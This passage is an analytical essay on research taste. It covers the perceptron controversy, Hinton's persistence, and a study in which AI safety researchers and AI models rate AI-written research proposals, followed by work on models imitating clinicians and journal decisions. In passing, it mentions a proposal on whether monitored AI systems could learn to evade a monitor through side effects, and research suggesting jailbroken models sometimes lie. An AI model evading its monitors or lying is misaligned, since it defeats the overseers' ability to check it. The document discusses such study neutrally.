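Experts also disagree about what AI will solve next. Fortnow has given up predicting it, but in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) he still says that P versus NP needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. After the proof that VP ≠ VNP, he argued that the larger problem was still far off because algebraic calculations may be much weaker than ordinary computing. A day later, Aaronson wrote that he felt "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP was near. His reason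 was that OpenAI had just proved that ω is greater than 2, which he had never expected to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. An outsider can follow both reasons but can't tell from them how much weight to give each one.

### Quick verdicts on steps, slow verdicts on approaches

Mathematicians are on Shanteau's list of true experts, and the feedback they get in training helps explain why. A student who guesses that a small claim is true can often find a proof or a counterexample the same afternoon. She does this thousands of times before she finishes her doctorate, and whether she was right doesn't depend on funding, equipment or anyone's opinion. Few other fields give such clear feedback, so a mathematician's hunch about the next step in an argument deserves considerable trust.

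A mathematician's hunches about whole approaches have been corrected far less than her hunches about statements. If she works on an approach for three years and fails, she may have been one idea away from success. Another person's success with a different approach doesn't show that hers was bad, either. Researchers may still find a proof that VP ≠ VNP through algebraic geometry, and it might teach them more than the existing proof.

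The fifth Polymath project, which began in 2010, worked on another of Erdős's problems. The problem is whether an endless list of +1s and −1s can keep its running total within a fixed limit, even when only every second entry is counted, or every third, and so on. The participants showed that solving the problem for a special type of list would be enough, but they could not do that, and the project stalled. In 2015, Tao used their approach to prove that no such list exists, although in 2012 there would have been good reason to call it a failure.

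## Neural networks: a research direction that lost the argument and later won

Neural networks looked like a failure for much longer than the fifth Polymath project did. A neural network is a set of simple connected units, loosely modelled on brain cells. The strengths of the connections, called weights, change as the network learns from examples. In the 1960s, most researchers in artificial intelligence abandoned this idea for symbolic AI, in which programmers give a computer explicit facts and rules. Today almost every leading AI system is a neural network. Both sides of the original dispute published their reasons, so we can check how good they were.

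### What Rosenblatt claimed

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, introduced the perceptron in the late 1950s. It had a grid of light sensors and a layer of units that each received signals from some of the sensors through fixed connections. An output unit multiplied each unit's signal by a weight, added up the results and switched on if the total exceeded a threshold. Whenever the answer was wrong, the machine adjusted the weights. Rosenblatt showed that if some setting of the weights solved a problem, this procedure would find one in a finite number of steps.

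The US Navy's research office, which paid for the work, announced the perceptron in July 1958. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". In the demonstration, a simulated perceptron learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right, and got 97 out of 100 right. Olazaran (1991) points out in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* that it could not have told squares from triangles if both shapes could appear on either side. It treated two images as similar only if they covered much the same part of the retina.

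Rosenblatt was more careful in his technical work. His 1962 book listed fifteen unsolved problems, including how to train a network with more than one layer of adjustable weights. He called separating a figure from its background one of the "most baffling impediments" to progress.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

Marvin Minsky, a leader of symbolic AI at MIT, had been at high school with Rosenblatt and often argued with him at conferences. He and the mathematician Seymour Papert spent several years working out what perceptrons could not do. The simplest example is exclusive-or, where the output should switch on if exactly one of two inputs is on. Let the inputs x₁ and x₂ be 0 or 1, and suppose the output switches on when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ. The weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold θ then have to meet four conditions:

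- Neither input is on: 0 ≤ θ
- Only the first is on: w₁ > θ
- Only the second is on: w₂ > θ
- Both are on: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ isn't negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ must be greater than θ. This contradicts the last condition, so no weights satisfy all the conditions, and training can't find any that do.

Adding one "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. Both inputs still connect directly to the output with weights of 1, and the output's threshold is 0.5. The hidden unit switches on only when both inputs are on, and its connection to the output has a weight of −2. With one input on, the total is 1, so the output switches on. With both on, the total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so it stays off. According to Olazaran, J. K. Hawkins had already explained in 1961 that exclusive-or needs an extra layer.

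In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) added proofs about larger images. They proved that determining parity, or whether the number of black points is odd or even, requires at least one unit to look at the entire retina, which defeats the purpose of combining many small, local observations.

They also proved that a perceptron whose units each take input from only a small patch can't determine whether a figure is all in one piece. Theirproof can be illustrated with a long figure in two pieces. A change at either end joins the pieces, but making both changes leaves two pieces again, so this is exclusive-or with the two ends as inputs. To classify the original figure and the two with a single change correctly, the perceptron's total must rise above the threshold after either change. No unit covers both ends, so when both changes are made the two increases add together, and the perceptron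 wrongly classifies the figure as a single piece.

Minsky and Papert had a practical objection too. Perceptrons usually worked well on very simple problems but got much worse as the problems became harder, and making the machines bigger rarely helped much.

### What they only guessed

These theorems did not rule out networks with several layers of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert offered only "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" about those networks. They saw no reason to expect the perceptron's virtues, such as its learning theorem, to carry over. But they called finding out whether they were right an important research problem, and allowed that someone might discover a powerful new theorem.

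This was a statement of research taste, and they labelled it as one. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls it the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. That is much easier to see now than in 1969, when nobody had a good way to train such a network.

David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in a 1970 review that people can't see parity or connectedness at a glance either. Nobody can tell by looking whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. He also complained that Minsky and Papert had treated a "temporary handhold" as "the final structure". Block thought that networks with more layers might do interesting things, but admitted that work on them had been difficult. Someone judging the dispute in 1970 would therefore have had proofs about the simple machine, but only two opposing hunches about networks with more layers.

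### How the field read the book

Most AI researchers treated the proofs as if they covered both. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, started his doctorate at the University of Edinburgh in 1972. In a 2024 interview for the university, he recalls the other students asking why he was bothering, since Minsky and Papert had proved that neural networks were nonsense.

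However, Olazaran's interviews show that two of the main research groups had given up before the book came out. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had "tried, and tried, and tried" to train several layers. Their single-layer method was proving very useful for antennas, so they concentrated on that. A group at the Stanford Research Institute ran short of money and ideas around 1966. They hired one of Minsky's former students to teach them LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI, and built a robot instead.

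Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons until he died in a boating accident in 1971, but he couldn't get the money for a large machine. The Navy's research office gave grants of about $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA, the defence agency that supported symbolic AI, could give hundreds of thousands or millions. Competition for money was also one reason for the book. Papert later admitted to "some hostility" and said that he and Minsky had thought the field was wasting funds on neural networks. In *One AI or Many?*, a 1988 essay on Daily Papert, he retells the affair as a fairy tale about two sister sciences.

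Olazaran concludes that the technical arguments did not force researchers to abandon neural networks, and that the side with more powerful allies won. He is right about the first point, but he goes too far when he treats the winning side's technical superiority as a result of its victory rather than a possible cause. Rosenblatt, Widrow and the Stanford Research Institute had all failed to find a good way to train networks with several layers, and they knew this without Minsky's critique.

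### The people who carried on

A few researchers kept working on neural networks through the 1970s, including Stephen Grossberg in the United States and Teuvo Kohonen in Finland. Hinton's supervisor in Edinburgh, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, had worked on them too but had recently switched to symbolic AI, and their meetings often became shouting matches. Hinton repeatedly asked for another six months to make neural networks work, promising to switch to symbolic AI if he failed.

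After his doctorate, Hinton couldn't find a job in Britain, where people thought neural networks were "kind of silly", as he says in *Geoffrey Hinton interview*. He got a fellowship in California and worked with the psychologist David Rumelhart, who was much more open to the idea. In 1986, Hinton, Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published an influential account of backpropagation, a method for training hidden layers.

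Backpropagation replaces the all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight makes a small change in the network's error, E. It works backwards from the output, layer by layer, to calculate how the error depends on each weight w. It then changes every weight by

Δw = −η ∂E/∂w,

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. Repeating this over many examples usually reduces the error. Unlike Rosenblatt's procedure, it comes with no guarantee of finding a perfect solution when one exists.

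Neural networks struggled for another two decades. In the 1980s, networks with many layers learned only fairly simple tasks, such as recognising handwriting, Hinton says in New Savanna's *Geoffrey Hinton neural network pioneer* (2019). *Modeling the 3D Milky Way using Machine Learning* (2020), an astronomy work that includes a short history of the field, adds that funders lost interest again because computers were too slow and training data was too scarce. Hinton recalls in a conversation transcribed by VoiceTube that data sets were still quite small in the 1990s.

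In 2009, two of Hinton's students used a neural network to improve slightly on the best speech recognition. In 2012, two other students of his, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a network called AlexNet in an image-recognition competition. Its five guesses included the right label for about 85 percent of the pictures, compared with 74 percent for the runner-up. Hinton says in WNYC Studios' *How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI* that this "opened the floodgates".

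### Bad judgment, missing facts or tacit knowledge

Some of the sceptics' reasoning was poor even by the standards of the time. Anyone who read the book could see that its main proofs didn't cover networks with several trainable layers. Hinton also thinks critics wrongly expected a training method to guarantee the right answer. They assumed that without a guarantee, a network would get stuck in a local optimum, a setting of the weights that no small change can improve even though a much better one exists elsewhere. He says people believed this for many years without checking whether it happened. Hinton was not neutral, but a judge could have asked the critics whether anyone had checked.

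The believers' main reason was easy to state. In an interview reposted by NewsLab, Hinton says there was "no other way the brain could work" except by learning the strengths of its connections. This is a good reason to think that some network can learn difficult things, but it doesn't show that anyone could build one in the 1970s or that it would resemble a perceptron. Minsky and Papert had already answered it by arguing that the brain starts with a lot of structure and still takes years to learn. Hinton gave this explanation decades later, so he may have made his early thinking sound clearer than it was.

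Neither side could have known how much computers would improve. Hinton says people in the early 1970s reasonably assumed that computers would never get a million times faster. In Edinburgh, about 40 researchers shared a machine with 64 kilobytes of memory. A reader commenting on *The Perceptron Controversy* argues that the hardware neural networks needed to succeed twenty years earlier would probably have been unaffordable.

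But a computer in 1969 could have trained a network to do exclusive-or by backpropagation. That would have shown that hidden layers can learn, though not that they would ever be useful. Nobody did it because researchers lacked the method. After 1986, they mostly lacked computing power and data. A debate in 1970 could have exposed the gap in Minsky and Papert's case, but it couldn't have supplied the method, the computing power or the data.

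There is little sign that the believers knew something they couldn't put into words. If working with neural networks gave people a feel for their promise, Widrow's group should have had it, but they left the field. Hinton was a beginner in 1972. He says that whenever he found a new way to display what was happening inside a network, he learned that his beliefs about it were wrong.

His conviction also misled him at least once. In the 1980s, he and Terrence Sejnowski developed another kind of network, the Boltzmann machine, and "were both convinced it was how the brain worked", he says in Sana Labs' *Geoffrey Hinton*. He no longer thinks so. He attributes his stubbornness partly to being an atheist child at a Christian school, where he got used to thinking everyone around him was wrong. That may explain why he kept going, but it gave nobody else a reason to agree with him. Nothing in these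 accounts requires him to have had an unspoken sense of what would work, though he may have had one.

### Wegener's evidence and the missing mechanism

In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton compares neural networks to continental drift, which he heard about on the radio as a boy. Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined. South America fits neatly against Africa, and rocks and fossils match across the ocean. Glaciers once scratched rocks in what are now the tropics, and there is coal in the Arctic. But the forces Wegener suggested were far too weak to move continents. Most geologists rejected the theory until the 1960s, when measurements of the ocean floor showed that it was spreading.

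Wegener had published all his reasons, so his critics' mistake was in how they weighed them. Like the scientists who rejected Polanyi's theory of adsorption, they had a fair objection but gave it too much weight. Not knowing of a mechanism is much weaker evidence against a theory than knowing none could exist. Wegener's case was also better than the case for neural networks in 1970, because he had several independent kinds of evidence, while Rosenblatt's supporters had mainly a comparison with the brain and some modest experiments.

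### The convinced people who were wrong

Conviction has kept people working on bad ideas too. In 1989, the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. Most laboratories that tried to repeat the experiment failed, but a few researchers carried on for decades. Many supporters of symbolic AI were as confident as Hinton. In 1981, Japan began a ten-year, $850 million computer project that relied heavily on their approach and fell well short of its goals.

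Hinton advises young researchers to keep working on an unpopular idea until they understand why it is wrong. The Varsity's *U of T professor emeritus Geoffrey Hinton wins the Nobel Prize* (2025) quotes him telling them not to let people call it nonsense "if you can't see why it's nonsense". He also says that most such ideas are wrong, a caveat that is easy to overlook when the advice comes from someone who has just won a Nobel Prize.

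Suppose that researchers have rejected 1,000 directions whose backers are convinced they will work, and that 10 eventually succeed. The backers are right only 1 percent of the time. But a reader could easily conclude that conviction is a sign of good taste, because historians write about the 10 that succeeded, and in every story somebody refuses to give up.

To judge whether conviction is evidence that a rejected direction will succeed, one would also need to know how often such directions succeed when their backers are lukewarm. If that rate is also 1 percent, conviction is not evidence of success. If it is 0.1 percent, directions with convinced backers are ten times as likely to succeed, although those backers are still wrong 99 times out of 100. Even then, convinced people might succeed more often because they work for longer, not because they have better judgment, since lukewarm backers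 tend to drop their ideas before anyone finds out whether they were good.

### Funding a few long shots

A funder can do well without being right very often. Allen Newell, a founder of symbolic AI, did not believe in neural networks, but he wasn't certain they were nonsense. Hinton says Newell thought it was good for Carnegie Mellon, a major centre of AI research, to have one person working on them.

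A simple calculation supports Newell. Suppose that each of the 1,000 rejected directions costs $1 million to pursue, and that each success is worth $500 million. The average gain per project, in millions of dollars, is

0.01 × 500 − 1 = 4.

A well-argued project that also costs $1 million but has a 30 percent chance of producing something worth $5 million has an average gain of 0.3 × $5 million − $1 million = $0.5 million. The long shots are eight times as profitable on average, even though 99 percent of them fail.

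This result depends on numbers that nobody knows. If only one direction in 1,000 succeeds, the funder loses half a million dollars per project on average. Delay also reduces the value of a success. AlexNet came 40 years after Hinton arrived in Edinburgh, and at a discount rate of 5 percent a year, $500 million in 40 years is worth about $71 million today. Even if one direction in 100 succeeds, the average project would then lose about $290,000. The funder also needs to back many projects, because with only 20, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent.

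A funder usually can't afford to support every rejected idea, so she still has to choose. She can at least ask what the next step would cost and whether the main objection is a proof or a guess. In 1970, a funder who asked those questions would have favoured small grants for work on training several layers, but not the large machine Rosenblatt wanted. A judge who can only declare one side the winner can't support part of the losing side's work.

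The funder must also decide when to stop. Marvin Denicoff, who helped the Navy's research office fund AI research, told Olazaran that he had often heard scientists say they would have succeeded with one more year or one more million dollars. Hinton told his supervisor much the same thing every six months.

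## Safety researchers discussing research proposals: the TASTE study

Hinton and his supervisor argued about neural networks for years, but nobody checked whether the arguments improved either man's judgment. Baig and colleagues checked something similar while building *TASTE*, their test of how well AI models judge research proposals. To get reliable human judgments to compare the models with, they had ten AI safety researchers rate proposals alone, discuss them in pairs and then rate them again. Across all the ratings, discussion did not bring the researchers' ratings any closer to those of colleagues who had not been part of the conversation. It may have helped with the judgments they felt sure of, which were about a fifth of the total.

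### How the researchers rated the proposals

Anthropic's AI model Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals. Baig and colleagues gave it 93 human-written project ideas from Anthropic's fellowship programme and had it work out what question might have led to each. The model then wrote 80 proposals per question, and several rounds of mostly automatic sorting cut these to three. The final set had 45 questions and 135 proposals of about 280 words each. One proposal concerned whether monitored AI systems could learn to evade a monitor from its side effects, such as delays.

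The raters had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, and four of them worked on each question. They imagined they were mentors choosing four-month projects for two research fellows, and scored each proposal from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (an idea worthy of a full-time researcher). They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. Then the four split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements, and revised their scores.

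Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair. Partners who have just talked may agree because one persuaded the other or gave way to be polite. Agreement with someone who never heard the conversation is more likely to come from something in the proposals.

In *Your comments are meaner than your score*, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2017) had experienced reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health score the same grant applications in separate simulated panels. Discussion brought scores closer together within each panel but not between panels. Someone who watched only one panel might reasonably have thought its members were converging on the right score.

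### What discussion changed

This is how often a researcher and the other pair preferred the same proposal, leaving out ties:

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% of 109 comparisons | 46% of 91 |
| Medium | 49% of 149 | 42% of 136 |
| Strong | 59% of 70 | 68% of 58 |
| All | 53% of 328 | 49% of 285 |

Two people choosing at random would agree half the time. The figures in the bottom row are close to that both before and after discussion, and only the 68 percent is much higher.

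The 68 percent figure rests on only 58 comparisons. If they were independent, the 95 percent interval would run from about 56 to 80 percent, but many involve the same proposals, so the true uncertainty is larger. The rise from 59 to 68 percent is about one standard error and could easily be due to chance. One researcher supplied 30 of the 58 comparisons. This researcher's agreement with the other pair barely changed, from 59 percent across all solo judgments to 62 percent on strongly confident judgments after discussion. The other six researchers who were ever strongly confident after discussion agreed with the other pair in 75 percent of their 28 comparisons.

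When a strongly confident researcher scored two proposals at least two points apart, the other pair agreed with that preference 46 percent of the time before discussion (26 comparisons) and 83 percent afterwards (18 comparisons). The increase is large, but it comes from the most favourable of several ways to divide a small data set.

Baig and colleagues tested whether discussion helped simply by pooling two opinions, which would require no arguments. They took the judgments that researchers had been sure of before talking and averaged their scores with their partners'. Agreement was 57 percent on 44 comparisons, no better than the 59 percent without averaging. They conclude that the conversations added something missing from the separate scores.

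That conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers also revised their confidence after talking. A researcher who had been sure might hear a good objection and lower her confidence to medium. Her judgment would then drop out of the group that reached 68 percent, but the averaging test would still include it.

This kind of sorting may account for most of the effect. Agreement rose among the strongly confident judgments but fell from 52 to 44 percent among the rest. People seem to have learned which of their opinions a colleague elsewhere would share. If the conversations had mainly improved the opinions themselves, agreement should have risen overall.

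An expert who has defended her view to a colleague and remains sure of it may still deserve more trust from a judge than one who has never had to defend it. But this is a much more limited claim than the claim that argument can transfer taste from one person to another.

### What they disagreed about

Baig and colleagues recorded the conversations, and an AI model, Fable 5, summarised them and assigned each of 129 disagreements a main cause:

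| Main cause of the disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
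| Other | 19% |

Misreading, ignorance of earlier work, confusing text and unclear questions together account for 37 percent of the disagreements, or about 48. Discussion should be good at resolving these without anyone having to put a trained instinct into words. A researcher who missed a sentence can reread it, and one who didn't know about an earlier experiment can look up the paper.

Surprisingly, then, overall agreement didn't rise. Before discussion, the researchers disagreed with the other pair in 47 percent of comparisons. If talking had turned 37 percent of those into agreements, overall agreement would have risen to about 70 percent. One explanation is that two people may still judge a proposal differently after correcting a misreading of it. Misreadings also produce some accidental agreements, which disappear when someone points out the mistake.

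Different expectations and weights account for another 44 percent, or about 57 disagreements. In one conversation, two researchers compared proposals about jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to break its own rules. The first researcher liked a proposal to check whether jailbreaks leave traces inside the model, because it was a simple first step and she hadn't seen a paper on it. The second thought it lacked novelty. He preferred another proposal and cited research suggesting that jailbroken models sometimes lie. She then gave the two proposals equal scores, though she still nominally ranked hers first. He told her, "if you think A is nicer, I respect that", and kept his own ranking.

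Each researcher could explain the reasons for their preference, and the other understood them. They still disagreed because one cared more about laying a foundation and the other about novelty. A judge could examine both reasons but would then have to decide which mattered more.

### How much of this was tacit

So the 44 percent is not a measure of tacit knowledge, because some disagreements about facts rest on experience that a researcher could describe. For example, she may expect a lie detector for AI models to fail on new models because the two she built last year did. This is relational knowledge in Collins's sense, and she could explain it in a minute if someone asked the right question.

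Other expectations are closer to Fermi's preference for paraffin. A researcher may feel that a certain kind of experiment never works but be unable to say what kind she means. Her partner can't assess her reason, but he could still ask her for a forecast, such as a 20 percent chance that the detector will catch more than half of a new model's lies. By comparing enough of her forecasts with the results, he could find out whether to trust her feeling even if she can't explain it.

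The weights are partly tacit too. Most researchers can say that they value novelty, but few could say how much extra novelty would make up for a one-in-four chance that the project fails. Polanyi's list of standards also left out these trade-offs. Someone else may be able to estimate the weights from a researcher's past scores, though. And where two people want different things from research, there may be no hidden knowledge behind their disagreement.

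The classification can't show how common any of this was, because Fable 5 worked from transcripts, which contain only what people said. If a researcher disliked a proposal for reasons she couldn't name and complained that it wasn't novel, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers praised the knit of the stockings, the transcript would show a disagreement about novelty.

### How the models did

For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only the clearest human preferences. After discussion, a researcher had to be strongly confident about both proposals and score them at least two points apart, and no proposal could appear in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs. The 77 percent estimate for humans is the rate at which other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal. Often none of these other researchers had scored both proposals, so the estimate usually combines one person's score for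 the first with another's for the second. On the 50 pairs where one of them had scored both, agreement was 83 percent.

The best of the 19 models, Fable 5, picked the researcher's favourite 60 percent of the time, and the worst, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 41 percent. The differences between the models may be due to chance. If 19 people tossed a coin to choose from each of 92 pairs, the highest scorer would typically get about 60 percent and the lowest about 40. The spread of the models' scores is also almost exactly what coin tossing would produce.

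Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48 to 60 percent as it did more reasoning before answering, and it was similar, at 62 percent, on the 52 pairs left after Baig and colleagues removed four proposals that each appeared in ten pairs. The estimate for humans fell to about 70 percent on those 52 pairs, which narrowed the gap from 17 points to 8. Much of the apparent human advantage therefore depends on the four removed proposals.

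Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of working as agents, but Baig and colleagues found that they scored 51 and 48 percent here, close to chance. Models this capable probably have some ability to compare two short proposals. The test may have missed it, either because the models judge proposals by different criteria from these researchers or because 92 pairs are too few to reveal a modest skill.

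### Telling a model the criteria

The models provide a direct test of whether a listener who is told judges better. The human raters had a rubric, a written list of instructions about what to reward and what to ignore. It told them, for example, to mark down ideas that a well-known paper had already covered, and not to mind fixable details such as which model an experiment would use. Baig and colleagues tried giving this rubric to the models. They also tried giving them examples of the researchers' past scores and comments:

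| Model | Neither | Rubric | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 46% | 60% | 54% | 59% |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 40% | 55% | 49% | 53% |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 46% | 51% | 35% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 46% | 48% | 53% | 54% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 58% | 59% | 65% | 66% |

The rubric raised the scores of all five models, by between 1 and 15 points. Among all 19 models, 15 improved and 4 got worse, with an average gain of between 4 and 5 points. Every model judged the same 92 pairs, so the 19 results are not independent. But the fairly consistent direction suggests that a page of criteria captures a small part of how the researchers judged proposals. It can't capture much more, because the human raters all had the same page and still agreed only 53 percent of the time when they worked alone.

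The models also failed to follow one of the rubric's clearest instructions, which was to judge the content of an idea and not how well it answers the question. When two proposals answered the same question, the models appeared, judging by their written explanations, to base 42 percent of their choices mainly on which one answered it better. Hiding the question worked better than the instruction, raising the accuracy of five leading models on such pairs by 17 points on average, though there were only 18 pairs.

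The examples had mixed effects. Kimi K3 gained 7 points and Opus 5 lost 11. The models' explanations show that they often looked for simple habits in a researcher's record. One explanation described a rater as a conservative scorer who mostly gave 3s, disliked projects built on synthetic data and occasionally gave a 4 to security tests on real software. A colleague who read the same record might have noticed the same things, but Baig and colleagues regard this as a crude shortcut and not the kind of judgment they hoped to see.

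### A cue the models saw and did not use

Baig and colleagues also used five models to pick the more important, the more tractable and the more novel proposal in each pair. They then correlated these answers with the models' own choices and with the researchers' choices. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two always moved together, and 0 that they were unrelated.

The models' views on which proposal was more important correlated strongly with their own choices (0.56 to 0.83) but only weakly with the researchers' choices (0.07 to 0.23). Their views on which was more novel were almost uncorrelated with their own choices, but correlated with the researchers' choices at 0.36 to 0.51.

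If the novelty scores were roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.4 would mean that the researchers preferred the proposal a model scored as more novel about two times in three. Most of these models would therefore have done better by choosing the proposal with the higher novelty score than by using their overall judgment. That rule came from the same 92 pairs, so it needs testing on other pairs, and a few frequently repeated proposals may account for some of the correlation.

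This is a good example of taste that an outsider can partly discover without an explanation. The rubric includes a penalty for already published work but no instruction to prefer the newer of two ideas. The researchers may have been responding to novelty itself or to something that often accompanies it, such as a sharper question. Only an experiment that varied one and not the other could separate these explanations.

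The researchers also tended to choose the proposal that the models rated *less* tractable, with correlations between about −0.3 and −0.4. Being hard to finish isn't normally a reason to prefer a project, so the preference may have another explanation. The more tractable proposals may also have been duller, or people may find ambition more attractive when they don't have to carry out the project.

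### Ten minutes, ten people and no outcomes

The raters had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals alone and 60 minutes to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal in total. That is very little time to judge a project that would occupy two people for four months. Much of the disagreement may come from haste, and given the number of misreadings, some of it probably does.

The proposals were also hard to tell apart. They had all come through the same sorting, and 72 percent of the researchers' scores were 2s or 3s. Two people with excellent taste might well disagree about two mediocre ideas. The 53 percent therefore doesn't show that safety researchers lack taste. They might agree much more when comparing a great project with a hopeless one.

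Ten raters from two neighbouring organisations are a small sample, and the researcher who supplied over half of the strongly confident comparisons also supplied 38 of the benchmark's 92 answers. Baig and colleagues also collected ratings from four of the ten researchers on another 24 questions, which used proposals based on published papers. They left these out because agreement was much lower, which they took as a sign of lower-quality data. They may be right, but agreement would also be low if researchers' tastes really differ, so leaving the data out makes agreement look more robust than it is.

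A more basic objection is that agreement isn't correctness. Suppose one of two proposals really is better, and each of two researchers independently picks it with probability q. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the chance of agreement is

a = q² + (1 − q)².

An agreement rate of 68 percent then corresponds to q = 0.8, and 53 percent to about 0.62. On these assumptions, researchers who seem to agree barely more often than chance could each be right about 62 percent of the time, which would be useful to a funder. But the formula requires their mistakes to be independent, and researchers who read the same blogs and work in the same buildings probably make some of the same mistakes. If they all overrate the same fashionable idea, for example, they will agree about it even though they are wrong.

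In December 2025, Baig and colleagues slipped two AI-written proposals, which they had chosen as the best of 40 from an earlier system, into the first round of selection for Anthropic's fellowship programme. One ranked 37th out of 74 and the other came last. Nobody noticed that a model had written them. Baig and colleagues take this partly as evidence that models can write respectable proposals and partly as a sign of how little a reviewer can tell in half an hour. The test did not measure whether the 36 proposals ranked above the better one led to better research.

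Models look much stronger when an experiment can settle the answer. On the machine-learning problems that Jaffe and Sherburn set, the leading models' efficiency with computing time has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, report a similar divide between tactical and strategic taste in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to come up with better questions. A model could also learn from which papers a field publishes or cites. Zhong and colleagues score models' proposals by their resemblance to later papers, but this still measures a community's preferences.

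To find out whether the ten researchers were right, someone would have to carry out the projects, including the ones they disliked, and then judge which results mattered. The rubric allows each fellow $15,000 a month for computing, so a project with two fellows could spend $120,000 on computing over four months. At that rate, the 50 proposals in the benchmark would cost up to $6 million and take 400 months of fellows' time.

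## Language models trained on journals' decisions without reasons

Carrying out every project that experts reject would be very expensive, but many of their decisions are already on record. With enough of them, an outsider can find the pattern even if the experts never explained any. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) fitted a simple formula to the judgments of each of 29 clinical psychologists, and most of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated.

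### Formulas that imitate clinicians

The clinicians looked at 11 personality test scores for each of 861 psychiatric patients and rated how psychotic, as opposed to neurotic, the patient seemed. For each clinician, Goldberg calculated the weighted sum of the scores that came closest to that clinician's ratings. He left the patients' actual diagnoses out of this calculation, so the formula could reflect only how the clinician tended to rate. Even so, 25 of the 29 formulas predicted the diagnoses better than the clinicians they were based on. The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.31 for the formulas and 0.28 for the clinicians. When Goldberg built the formulas from only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72 percent still predicted better than their clinician.

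Goldberg's explanation is the clinicians' inconsistency, which a formula doesn't share. In his notation, the formula's accuracy is G·Rₑ. Rₑ is how well the best possible weights predict the diagnoses, and G is how closely the clinician's formula agrees with that best one. The clinician's own accuracy is

G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²),

where Rₛ measures how closely the clinician sticks to the formula, and C measures how far the departures from it pick up something that the best formula misses. For the average clinician, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The formula therefore scores 0.68 × 0.46, or about 0.31. Straying from it cost the clinician about 0.07, and the insight in those departures won back only about 0.05.

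Kahneman and Klein cite a large 2008 review that found the same effect in many other studies. But the effect disappeared when Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 clinicians. The average reached 0.35 and its formula only 0.33, because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency.

The weights that the formulas took from the clinicians contained almost no expertise. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* reports a test in which Dawes and a colleague used random weights, fixing only the direction of each score, meaning whether a high value pointed towards psychosis or away from it. On Goldberg's patients, the random formulas averaged 0.30, and a formula with equal weights reached 0.34. Dawes thinks that experts know which features to look at and which way they point, but are bad at adding them up. In one of his examples, doctors examined biopsies from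 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula combining the separate features they had recorded did.

This is fairly encouraging for legibility, since an expert can often say in a sentence whether a feature counts for or against a case. But someone has to turn every case into numbers before these formulas can be used, and there is no agreed set of 11 scores for a research proposal. A language model can learn directly from the text.

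### Four tiers and no reasons

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, used academic journals in place of clinicians. They sorted the journals of eight social sciences into four tiers, called exceptional, strong, fair and limited. An AI model then condensed published articles into pitches of 120 to 150 words, leaving out the authors, the journal and the results. One pitch proposes an experiment on whether recruiters judge applicants differently if their CVs list video gaming instead of volleyball. The test is to identify from a pitch which tier of journal published the article. Each tier supplied a quarter of the test pitches, so random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

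For the main experiment, Gong and colleagues fine-tuned language models on older pitches. Each example was a pitch followed by one word, its tier. The models saw no referee's report and no editor's letter. In management, the one field where the study also tested people, the results were:

| Who or what judged the pitches | What it had to go on | Correct tier |
|---|---|---|
| Four fine-tuned models | 4,479 pitches with their tiers | 55.0–59.2% |
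| Journal editors and board members, by majority vote | Experience and written criteria | 41.6% |
| Junior researchers, by majority vote | Less experience and the same criteria | 40.8% |
| Models trained to reason in writing | Tiers, used to reward their reasoning | 40.3% |
| Eleven untuned frontier models, on average | Written criteria | 31.1% |

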